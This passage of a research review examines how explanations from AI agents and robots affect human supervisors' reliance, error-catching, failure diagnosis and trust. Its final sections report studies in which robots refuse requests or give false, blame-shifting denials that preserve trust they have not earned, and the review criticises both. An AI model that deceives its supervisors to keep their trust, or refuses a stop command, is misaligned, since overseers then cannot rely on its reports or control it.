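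*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how experts use a display. The researchers asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while two software agents directed simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, followed rules, while the other, Falcon, optimised the plans of many aircraft at once and drew them on the screen. For both agents, the screen marked the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant to its decision about a given plane.

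The marks let controllers find a mistake in Hawk's reasoning. Hawk had treated one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". The controllers could catch this because they knew what a safe rate of approach looks like and could see the actual speeds. On another occasion the display didn't help at all, and they couldn't work out why Hawk was still steering a plane that could have gone back to its own navigation. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but harder to interpret.

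Controllers often judged that the agents' work fell short of professional standards, even when it was safe, and became more negative as they saw the same failing again. Procter and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary and did not measure how many proposals controllers accepted or rejected. The sessions show that experts can use an explanation to criticise an agent, but not how often they would do so unprompted during a busy shift.

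### Why a reason can make an error easier to accept

An explanation can make people more likely to accept an AI system's errors by sounding competent, by reinforcing a recommendation they have already seen, or by making a check seem unnecessary. Recent studies using text and puzzles distinguish these effects somewhat better than the vehicle experiments do. But the text and puzzle studies did not involve embodied agents, so they are evidence about how people read AI output, not how they supervise robots.

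In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students did visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence stayed about the same (3.66 and 3.61 out of 5). The explanation then made them more confident (3.81) without making them more accurate (48.8%).

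Fluent writing may be part of the cause, but the study can't show that. Half of the explanations were heatmaps with no text, and nobody compared a well-written explanation with a clumsy one that had the same content.

There is better evidence that people with a firm view of their own are less likely to adopt a recommendation, whether it is good or bad. When students disagreed with the AI, those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and those most confident switched 36% of the time. A remote supervisor who has just joined the scene rarely has a firm view, and the robot's proposal may be the first account of the situation they get, so anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, should be strong.

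*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people get information without a recommendation. People checked whether sentences written by an AI were factually accurate, with help from a second AI that searched the web. Different groups saw different parts of the second AI's output. The comparison below covers 280 sentences on which the second AI had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

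| What people saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Significantly worse than no assistance |

Showing people only the evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped people more when the assistant was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A verdict alone did not cause a significant drop in accuracy. The harm appeared when the verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score, which suggests that a recommendation is most misleading when something seems to support it.

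When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with people who had become better at fact-checking, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with confidence scores made them less accurate. An explanation that helps a new supervisor might therefore hinder an experienced one, much as some displays slowed expert Minecraft players.

A robot could give evidence without a recommendation by showing the supervisor a corridor camera picture before the proposed route. This could work when the supervisor approves routes in advance, but in a five-second decision it would take time the supervisor needs to judge the proposal. No study here has tried it with a robot.

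### The same kind of explanation on two tasks

Explanations can also help people catch more errors. Cohen and colleagues ran two further studies, one with visual puzzles and the other with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. In both studies, the AI answered six of ten questions correctly, and each group had 20 people. The last column is stricter than a correct rejection rate because people had to both reject the AI's answer and find the right one.

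| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Kept the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
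| Logic questions | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, the AI's explanations improved both rates. People who read them answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 48.5% for people who saw only its answer. On the visual puzzles, people with explanations corrected the fewest errors, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

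A plausible reason is that a logical argument in words is easy to check against a question in words. The reader can reread the sentence the explanation relies on and see whether it supports the conclusion. To check a verbal explanation of a visual pattern, they first have to translate it into shapes and positions. A supervisor who reads "bed across the main corridor" has to do something similar, unless the display also marks the bed in the picture.

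The two tasks also used different AI models, and the explanations may have differed in quality, so the comparison can't show that the match between words and task caused the result. It does rule out any general claim that explanations prevent overreliance or that they cause it. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

### Does cheaper checking solve the problem?

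The most promising defence of explanations is that they help when they make checking cheaper. It rests on a view of overreliance as a reasonable response to limited time. Gegoff and colleagues draw on theories in which people attend to information according to its expected value and the cost of getting it. In a simplified version, checking a proposal is worthwhile when

q × r × L > k

Here q is the chance that the proposal is wrong, r is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss if a wrong proposal goes ahead, and k is the cost of checking.

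Suppose a wrong detour wastes ten minutes, and opening the corridor camera takes eight seconds and reveals 90% of errors. If the robot is wrong once in 20 proposals, a check saves 27 seconds on average, well over the eight it takes. If the robot is wrong once in 100, a check saves only 5.4 seconds, so a sensible supervisor who cares only about time will skip it. An explanation that opens the right camera automatically might cut the checking time to three seconds, which would make checking worthwhile again. At one error in 1,000, a check saves about half a second, and hardly any explanation could make it quick enough. Longer checks are justified if a wrong turn leads into an isolation ward, because the loss from an error is then much larger.

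The same inequality shows how an explanation can do harm. A fluent explanation may lead the supervisor to believe that the robot is wrong once in 100 times when it is actually wrong once in 20. The supervisor would then skip a check that was worth making, even though the explanation made the check easier.

Some evidence fits the defence. In the delivery-robot study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, the comparisons that helped people reject bad routes reduced the check to simple arithmetic. The logic questions fit too. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. Deciding first doesn't reduce the effort of checking, but it means people have done some of the work before the advice appears.

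The vehicle experiments are harder to reconcile with it. The more transparent displays surely made the aid's calculations easier to check, since they put the numbers on the screen. People made correct decisions faster, by about one second in the 200-mission experiment and 4.5 seconds in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, but they caught no more errors. They seem to have used the effort they saved to decide faster. If so, easier checking lets people catch more errors, but they may get through more proposals instead.

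How often the agent is wrong may determine whether explanations help people reject its bad proposals. Transparency helped people reject bad plans in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, where the aid was wrong in 38% of missions. Explanations also helped in the delivery-robot study, where the aid was wrong in half of the scenarios, and on the logic questions, where it was wrong 40% of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues found no improvement in an experiment where the aid recommended the wrong vehicle in only 25% of missions. When errors are frequent, checking often catches one, which gives people a reason to keep checking. But frequent errors aren't enough, as the AI was also wrong on 40% of the visual puzzles, where explanations didn't help. The studies differ in so many other ways that the link to error rate is only a hypothesis.

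This result would be awkward for hospitals if it held up, because nobody would deploy a delivery robot that chose the wrong route 40% of the time. The most reliable aid in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment still gave inaccurate information on one mission in ten, far more often than a supervisor should tolerate from a working robot. A more realistic test would give supervisors an agent that makes one error in 100 proposals and run long enough to count the errors they miss. It could also mix in deliberately wrong proposals, which the software would block if a supervisor accepted them, to see whether occasionally finding one keeps people checking.

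## Diagnosing and correcting a robot's failures

Supervisors can't prevent every failure by rejecting bad proposals, because some errors appear only once the robot acts. Suppose the hospital's robot also has an arm and is fetching a cup from a ward kitchen counter. It reaches forward, stops and pulls its arm back without the cup. Somebody has to notice the failure, find its cause and repair it. The message "I could not pick up the cup" is enough to reveal the failure, but not to show whether to move the cup, move the robot or call a technician.

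### Warning before the arm moves

Many robots run a behaviour tree, a program that arranges the robot's steps in branches. Each branch ends in a single action, such as "find the cup" or "close the gripper". Each action returns whether it has succeeded, failed or is still running, and the branches above it use that result to determine whether the robot continues, retries or gives up. When an action fails, the tree records which action failed but not why.

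LeMasurier and colleagues added assumption checkers to such a tree. Each one tests a condition that the robot's actions depend on. A checker can run before an action (is the cup within reach?), after it (did the camera find a cup?) or throughout it (is the camera picture up to date?). If the condition doesn't hold, the robot can stop early and say which condition failed: "The cup is out of reach, so I will not be able to pick it up."

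In one study, 186 people recruited online watched three videos of a robot failing to move a screw from a bin to a tray. Each video showed a different failure and a different kind of message from the robot. One message reported only that the task had failed, another named the failed action, and the third named the broken assumption. After each video, people picked the cause from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly.

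| What went wrong | Told only of the failure | Told the failed action | Told the broken assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Somebody moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Naming the broken assumption worked best for all three failures. When the bin was empty, about 52% of people who heard the failed action concluded, wrongly, that there were screws in it and the robot couldn't detect them, compared with 5% of those who heard only that the task had failed. The message was true, since the robot had not detected a screw. But a supervisor who drew the same conclusion might clean the camera when the bin needed refilling. Across the three failures, people were also more confident in their answers after hearing the failed action (5.72 out of 7) than after hearing only that the task had failed (5.21).

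The messages about assumptions came earlier and contained more information, so the study can't show that the early warning itself helped people find the cause. Participants also didn't have to repair anything. The researchers inserted every checker by hand, and a robot built this way gives no warning when it breaks an assumption that nobody listed. Every warning in the videos was correct, but an oversensitive checker in a hospital would raise false alarms.

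### Errors the robot does not know about

A checker relies on the robot's own information, so it may miss an error in that information. If the robot has mistaken a sugar bowl for the cup, every check may pass and the robot will deliver the sugar bowl. A supervisor can catch this kind of error beforehand only if the robot shows what it believes.

*Human-in-the-loop error detection* (2024) tested whether people notice such errors. At a museum in Vienna, 31 visitors arranged six objects on shelves. Pepper, a humanoid robot with a built-in tablet, scanned the shelves and reported where it had detected each object. It reported in speech, in a picture on the tablet or in both, and every visitor tried all three. The robot's errors were unscripted, and in most of them it failed to detect an object.

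Errors occurred in 39 of the 93 interactions, and visitors correctly identified them on a questionnaire in 31 of those 39, a good result for people with no training. However, in seven of the 31, the visitor had told the robot that its report was correct. A robot in actual use would have kept its false belief even though the visitor had recognized the error.

Speech may make omissions easier to overlook. In one interaction, the robot left out three of the six objects, and the visitor confirmed the report even though they told a researcher that objects were missing. The researchers suggest that people may confirm a spoken report because everything in it is true, but expect a picture to be complete. Five of the nine interactions in which visitors misjudged the report involved speech alone, but nine cases are too few to compare the formats. Some visitors also reported one error and missed another.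 Similarly, people who repaired multi-robot specifications believed they had finished when errors remained.

Many visitors tested the robot on purpose. They hid one object behind another four times in the second round and five times in the third, but never in the first. Such testing can teach people the robot's limits, as the exercises with glass doors and lasers did, but it can also lead them to false conclusions. One visitor accidentally left a tin of solder beside the shelf, and the robot reported it as on the shelf because the programmed shelf area was slightly too wide. The visitor wrongly concluded that the robot looked for the same set of objects every time.

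The task was about as easy as checking a robot's beliefs can be, because the visitors had just placed the six familiar objects themselves and the robot asked them directly whether its report was right. A hospital robot's map contains far more facts, and the robot's supervisor can see only a few of the places the map covers.

### One failed grasp, three messages

Once someone has noticed the failed grasp, they need to know what caused it. The cup may be out of reach, hidden behind a jug, or too close to the jug for the gripper to fit around it, or the gripper may be jammed. The robot could give any of three messages.

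| Message | What the supervisor learns | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| "I could not pick up the cup." | The grasp failed | Guess, or tell the robot to try again |
| "I could not pick up the cup because it is out of reach." | The robot judged the cup to be too far away | Move the cup or the robot |
| "I drove up to the counter and found the cup, but I could not pick it up because it is out of reach." | The robot also recorded the drive and the search as successful | Check that the robot is really at the counter |

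The history in the third message matters if the robot has misjudged its position and stopped half a metre short of the counter. A supervisor who reads "I drove up to the counter" and sees the gap on camera has found a navigation fault. If the message gave only the cause, the supervisor might ask a nurse to push the cup forward, and the robot would fail again the next day.

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) compared explanations of a robot's failures. Seventy non-experts watched a simulated robot try to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter and fail for one of six reasons. For each failure, they named the fault and chose a remedy. They did this for six failures without help, then for 12 more in one of five conditions: no explanation, the failed action, the action and why it failed, the action and the last successful step, or all three.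 The researchers measured how much each person's F1 score improved between the two stages.

Explanations that included the cause of a robot's failure clearly helped people diagnose it and probably helped them choose a remedy. People who got these explanations improved more at naming the fault than people who got no explanation (p = 0.001) or an explanation without the cause (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing a remedy than people who got no explanation (p = 0.007).

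The case for adding history is weaker. The two groups that got history did better than the group with no explanation on both measures, but one of the two also got the cause. The full message was most useful for faults inside the robot, which people couldn't see. For these, it improved naming the fault (p = 0.002) and choosing the remedy (p = 0.044) compared with no explanation. For visible faults, it significantly improved only naming the fault. Each condition had 13 to 15 people, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

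Describing the events that led to a failure without giving its cause can even be harmful. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) analysed 238 people's responses to videos of a simulated inspection robot failing at a petrol station. People identified the fault before and after reading a message from the robot. The control message only restated the robot's goal. Messages that gave the cause made people's answers more accurate, whether or not they included the history. A message that described the journey and the stop but not the cause did not improve accuracy, yet it significantly raised people's confidence, perhaps because a detailed account of the events felt like an explanation of them.

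People in these studies only said what they would do. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had 55 people help a real robot fill a shelf over four rounds. When the robot failed, it gave one of the three kinds of message and asked for help.

The explanation mattered more for some failures than others. When the robot couldn't pick something up, everyone who was told only which action had failed still solved the problem, probably because they could see what was wrong. When it couldn't put an object on the shelf because the right spot was out of reach, two of the 11 people who were told only which action had failed put the object in the right place in the first round. Twenty of the 33 who were also told the cause and the history did so. Khanna and colleagues think the others may have missed that the lower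 shelf was the problem and used the upper one.

At least part of this improvement may come from a more specific request rather than from the cause or the history. At the end of the fullest message, the robot asked the person to put the object in the place the robot couldn't reach. In the shorter messages, it only asked the person to place the object "for me".

More information didn't always help. When an object was too heavy for the robot to carry, nine of the 11 people who heard only which action had failed solved the problem in the first round, compared with six of the 11 who also heard the cause. That difference could be due to chance, and everyone who heard the cause succeeded by the third round. People's success differed significantly between the three messages, but their satisfaction with the explanations did not.

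The robot may not need to repeat the full message every time. One group heard the full message in the first round and only the failed action after that. By the fourth round, seven of the 11 people in this group placed the out-of-reach object correctly, compared with eight of the 11 who always heard the full message and two of the 11 who never did. The groups are too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that people remember a cause they have heard. A short message is therefore risky if the same failure later has a different cause.

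### The cause or the remedy?

If a better instruction helped, a robot could recommend an action ("move the jug") instead of diagnosing the failure ("the jug is hiding the cup"). *A Tale of Two Suggestions* (Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova, 2020) compared the two approaches with 200 people recruited online.

Participants had to get a robot to bring a cup to a couch after something had gone wrong. In one scenario, a jug hid the cup. In another, the robot was wrong about its location and drove to the wrong places. At each step, participants could pick a diagnosis from a list of 11 and had to choose one of 17 actions. The website then played a video of a real robot carrying out that action. Participants had up to 20 actions to solve the problem.

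One group of 20 got no suggestions. The other nine groups got suggested diagnoses, recommended actions or both, which were accurate 100%, 90% or 80% of the time.

| Compared with no suggestions | Named the problem correctly | Chose the best next action | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | More often | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Recommended actions | No clear difference | More often | More often |
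| Both | More often | More often | More often |

People who got only diagnoses understood the problem better but weren't clearly better at solving it. The share of people who solved it ranged from 60% in the group with 90% accurate diagnoses to 100% in the group with fully accurate recommendations. But an accurate top recommendation was always the next step on the shortest path to the goal, so someone could succeed by following it each time without knowing what was wrong.

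The results on inaccurate advice are harder to interpret. People solved the problem less often with 90% accurate suggestions than with 100% or 80% accurate ones. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people trusted the 90% accurate advice too much. They also see signs that this drop did not occur when recommendations came with diagnoses, and conclude that diagnoses probably reduce the harm from bad advice.

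This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 90% groups got wrong suggestions on their second and 12th actions, and the 80% groups on their second, fifth, 12th and 15th. The two levels of accuracy were therefore identical through the fourth action, and three of the four scenarios could be finished in three or four actions. With 20 people per group, the dip at 90% may be partly due to chance. The statistical model also did not test whether the effect of accuracy depended on the type of suggestion.

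A diagnosis should protect people most when it is right and the recommendation is wrong. If the diagnosis is that the jug is hiding the cup but the recommendation is to restart the camera, a supervisor can spot the contradiction. The experiment didn't test this, because the diagnoses were wrong whenever the recommendations were. Banerjee and colleagues still advise showing both, which seems sensible as long as the supervisor has time to read them.

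### Models that diagnose failures

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the explanations or worked out the correct diagnoses in advance, but a working robot has to produce its own. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and produce text, can describe a failed grasp from camera images. But the camera may show a jug in front of the cup when the robot stopped because it had recorded its gripper as already full. A model given only the picture would then produce a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

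*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) gives a language model information from the robot's own software so that it can explain failures and suggest recoveries. In tests, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and about 79% of errors in the robot's record of the situation. Its recovery suggestions were correct 78% of the time, slightly less often than the least accurate advice that Banerjee and colleagues gave people. A vision-language model without the robot's information did considerably worse on all of these tests. The paper leaves a user study to future work, so these figures don't measure whether supervisors can use the system's diagnoses.

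Developers also need many examples of failure to train such models. For *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) altered recordings of successful robot tasks to create failures and generated step-by-step reasoning about them. A model trained on this data checks both the robot's plan and how the robot carries it out. When the researchers connected it to a robot's control system, the robot completed more tasks in simulation and in the real world. This is good evidence that the diagnoses help the robot's software, but a supervisor might not understand them or notice when they are wrong. *RoboFAC* (2025) uses videos of robot failures to train a model to analyse what happened and suggest corrections.

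Even a correct diagnosis may be hard to act on. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) sorted 180 failures by type. The most common were misaligned grasps (32%), then letting go or placing an object at the wrong time (18%) and drifting off course when something blocked the view (15%). A message such as "the gripper closed too far to the left" would correctly describe many of these failures. It could help a developer who can retrain the model, but not a remote supervisor who is only allowed to stop, start or park the robot.

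Letting a supervisor type a correction may not help much. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) points out that most earlier systems give their feedback as text, which limits recovery because current vision-language-action models follow instructions unreliably. An instruction such as "Grip the cup further to the right" might therefore have little effect even if it is correct.

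*Why did I fail?* (2022) produces contrastive explanations of failed actions, which suit failures caused by wrong positioning. The method learns a model of how an action's conditions affect its success, then compares the failure with the most similar situation in which the action would have worked. For the cup, it might report that the grasp would have succeeded if the gripper had been two centimetres lower. One drawback, according to the paper, is that learning these relationships takes a lot of data.

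Das and colleagues used an older kind of neural network to generate failure explanations and tested them on people. They trained ten versions of the network on kitchen scenes and tried them on office scenes, where the explanations were exactly right 82% of the time on average. They then showed explanations from the best version to some of 41 new participants. These participants were better at naming the fault than those given no explanation (p < 0.001), and about as good as those given handwritten ones. Handwritten explanations also helped people choose a remedy, compared with no explanation (p = 0.038), but the improvement from generated ones fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

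Das and colleagues chose the best version of the network by its score on the same office scenes that they then showed to people, so it would probably make more mistakes in an unfamiliar building. They report people's overall improvement, which doesn't show what people did when an explanation named the wrong cause.

### Naming what the robot is unsure about

Moving the cup or the jug repairs one delivery. If the robot has learned the wrong priorities, somebody has to teach it better ones. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a robot arm that learns how to carry a mug of coffee from people who guide it by hand. It has to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from people and laptops. The robot assumes that the probability of a person demonstrating a particular movement is

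P(movement) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

Here φᵢ measures one feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight θᵢ is how much the feature matters to the person, and βᵢ is how consistently they paid attention to it while demonstrating. The sum covers all the features.

θᵢ and βᵢ appear only as a product, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't separate them. If the arm passes the laptop at very different distances in different demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop (θᵢ is near zero), or they may have been too busy keeping the mug upright (βᵢ is near zero). The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been attending to them, and reports, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. When the person gives new demonstrations, the robot assumes that the person is attending to that feature.

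In the user study, 12 people taught a real robot arm in response to three kinds of request. The robot either just asked for demonstrations, first showed the movement it would currently make, or named the feature it was unsure about. In each condition, people gave three demonstrations for each of two problem features. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the movements that the robot's learned reward favoured, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available movements.

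| | Simple request | Shows its movement | Names the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward quality | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Time per demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that improved the reward. The improvement was significant compared with the other two approaches, but it was only about 2% of the full range. Workload, time and preference did not differ significantly, so the explanation led to better corrections without making the work noticeably easier.

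The improvement also depended on the robot treating the new demonstrations as mainly informative about the feature it had named. Without this weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation still matters, because the robot has good reason to use the weighting only if it knows what the person was attending to. People who heard the name of the feature mostly reported emphasising it, whereas people who watched the robot's movement often misidentified the problem.

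In this study, the robot always named the right feature. If it had asked about the laptop when the real problem was its distance from people, the weighting would have led it to learn from the wrong part of each demonstration. Showing the movement as well might help people catch such a mistake, though the study did not test the question and the movement together. One participant who preferred watching the movement said seeing the path the robot rated best made its flaws easier to identify.

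## Trust after errors, refusals and wrong explanations

After somebody repairs a robot, its supervisor has to decide how closely to watch it. Suppose a delivery robot took blood samples to the wrong laboratory on Monday because its software had two room numbers mixed up. On Tuesday it displays "Sorry about yesterday. It won't happen again." Whether the supervisor should believe this depends mostly on whether anybody has corrected the room numbers.

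Raising trust, repairing it and calibrating it are different aims. Repair restores trust lost after a failure, while calibration may require lowering trust. Repair helps oversight if a technician has fixed the fault, if the robot didn't cause the failure, or if the supervisor overreacted. If the room numbers are still wrong, the supervisor was right to lose trust on Monday, and Tuesday's apology does harm if it restores that trust.

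| | Supervisor's trust is high | Supervisor's trust is low |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot is reliable on this route** | Trust should stay high. "Ten minutes late because the lift was out of order" stops a harmless delay from reducing it. | Trust should rise. "The ward entered the wrong room number, and a nurse has corrected it" gives a reason. |
| **The robot is unreliable on this route** | Trust should fall. "This route has two glass doors, which the laser can't detect" gives a reason. | Trust should stay low. "The room numbers have not been corrected yet" stops a few lucky deliveries from raising it. |

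A study that reports only a rise in trust hasn't shown which row its robot was in.

### Watching a new robot less

An explanation can affect how closely people watch a robot even if it hasn't failed yet. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) measured neglect tolerance by having 60 people play Snake, a video game they couldn't pause, while a small robot drove across a map on the table beside them. The participants also had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space.

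Half of the participants heard only that instruction. The other half also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Everyone watched three runs of about a minute, each on a different map. The robot made no error in one run, entered a forbidden square early in another, and entered one near the end of the other.

On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys in Snake and lost fewer games, which suggests they were paying more attention to the game and less to the robot. By the third map, the two groups played about equally well. The overall pattern was statistically significant for key presses (p = 0.045) and lost games (p = 0.014), but the differences on individual maps were not. The explanation had no clear effect on trust ratings, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behavior.

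People with the explanation paid more attention to the game but reported the robot's errors just as quickly as the others, which suggests calibration rather than complacency. The explanation may also have given them a standard to judge the robot by. After an error, they were the most inclined to say the robot was malfunctioning, whereas the other group had never been told that entering the squares was a mistake.

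But the robot entered forbidden squares in two runs out of three, so anyone who relaxed because it was "programmed to avoid" them had too much confidence in it, even if no harm resulted. The errors were also so easy to catch that almost everyone reported them quickly and accurately, which left little room to detect complacency. A delivery robot that makes one error a week, two floors away from its supervisor, would be a much harder test. To tell calibration from complacency, researchers would need to give the same explanation for a robot that keeps to its programming and one that often doesn't, then see whether people learn to check the second one more.

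### Robots that acknowledge a failure

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied repeated robot failures in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. Fifty-four people each solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it were holding something.

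Each person saw the robot react to failure in three ways. In one, the robot carried on without comment. In another, it announced that "something might have gone wrong" and asked the person to make any repairs. In the third, it named the failure, apologised, and fixed the problem itself if it had misplaced or dropped a piece.

People's average trust rating for the robot fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first one. When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grasp one, both kinds of acknowledgement led to clearly higher trust than silence did, and the two did not differ significantly. When the robot had frozen, acknowledging it made no significant difference. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people may see a short pause as normal and that calling it a failure might even lower trust.

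Some of the extra trust seems deserved. A robot that reports its own failures needs less watching than one that doesn't, and a robot that also repairs them needs less still. But the questions were about how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot was, and the robot that asked for help had failed in the same way as the silent one and left the same repair to the person. People may have been rating how useful it was as a partner, or only how polite it was.

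The comments suggest that acknowledging a failure has a more practical benefit, because it can keep people from blaming themselves. When the robot misplaced a piece and carried on, one participant said "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong," and another was unsure whether to help. The study didn't measure how often people noticed or repaired the failures, so it can't show whether acknowledgement improved their responses. Self-blame is still a plausible danger for oversight, because a supervisor who thinks the mistake is their own won't correct the robot.

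Whether a robot repeated the same failure or failed in different ways made no significant difference to people's trust in it. After the second failure, people rated the robot as less intelligent if the failure was of a new kind than if it repeated the first, but this difference was gone by the third failure. The lower rating is sensible, since a robot that fails in several ways may have more faults than one that repeats the same failure, which probably has only one.

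### Explaining a refusal

A robot can also lose trust by declining a request, even for a good reason. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), Webb, Huang and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot didn't come when a player called it. It was helping someone out of the building, but the player couldn't see that. Half of the players got the message "I'm busy," and the other half got "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." In both versions the robot came 30 seconds later.

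The game asked players several times how much they trusted the robot, from 1 to 10.

| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Refusal with a reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason did little to reduce the immediate loss of trust, but players who heard it regained almost all of their trust by the end, while the others regained about half. The difference at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

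The reason made less difference on a longer trust questionnaire given before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the reason and 5.8 points with it. Webb and colleagues point out that only the fall without the reason was statistically significant (p = 0.047 against 0.09), but the two falls are almost the same size, so this isn't evidence that the reason helped. "I'm busy" is also rude, so a polite refusal without a reason would have been a fairer comparison.

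In this game the trust repair was justified because the robot's reason was true and its priorities were good, but the players had no way to know that. A robot that was stuck behind a door could presumably have recovered just as much trust by falsely giving the same reason. The study also did not measure reliance, since players had to use the robot for some fires whether they trusted it or not. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people with a free choice might have stopped calling it.

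A request for help also differs from an order to stop. If the hospital supervisor asks the delivery robot to collect another box, "delivering urgent blood first" is a useful answer. But these results don't justify letting the robot refuse a stop command, even if it explains the refusal well.

### Explaining, apologising and denying

A hospital delivery experiment did give people a choice. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, analysed data from 16 people who each completed 60 simulated medicine deliveries online. For each delivery they could send a robot by itself or drive it by remote control. The robot succeeded 75% of the time when it went by itself. When it failed, it gave one of four kinds of message:

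- a short explanation, such as having mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, such as a smudge on the camera that a member of staff had since cleaned
- an apology with a promise that it wouldn't happen again
- a denial, such as that nobody had been there to receive the delivery

The researchers fitted a model in which each person is always in either a high-trust or a low-trust state. They inferred the state from people's choices and estimated how often each event moved people from one state to the other. In the high-trust state, people sent the robot alone on all simple deliveries and 91% of those with several stops, compared with about half the time in the low-trust state. The model's estimates rose and fell with people's own trust ratings.

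| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |

Denial preserved trust best, and the long explanation rebuilt it best. A successful delivery rebuilt trust about twice as often as the best message did.

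These differences are uncertain. Even if everyone had always sent the robot, there would have been only about 240 failures, or roughly 60 for each kind of message, and the model splits those again between high and low trust. Every failure also came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four kinds was better than no message.

The scoring raises a bigger problem, because participants were told to maximise their score, and to do that they should have driven the robot by hand every time. Driving earned 30 points. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 and a failed one lost 100, so at a 75% success rate, sending it earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average. Sending it would have scored better only if it succeeded in more than about 87% of deliveries. By this measure the robot belonged in the bottom row of the table, and any message that preserved or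 rebuilt trust led people towards the worse choice. Participants may have had other reasons to send the robot, since driving took time and effort, but a study in which trust repair lowers the expected score gives little reason to recommend it.

The messages also had no connection with the robots' performance, since the success rate stayed at 75% whether or not a robot had reported a clean camera. In a real hospital, "nobody was there to receive the delivery" would be valuable if true, because the supervisor would know that the failure was little evidence against the robot. If it were false, it would preserve trust that the failure had shown to be undeserved. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault. Blaming outside causes also repaired trust better than the other explanations did in a study by Bai and Chen, which Webb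 and colleagues cite. The excuses that repair trust best may therefore be the ones a supervisor most needs to check, for instance by asking the ward.

Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Nesset and others in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no response. People are roughly right to react this way, though they do so only after a second failure.

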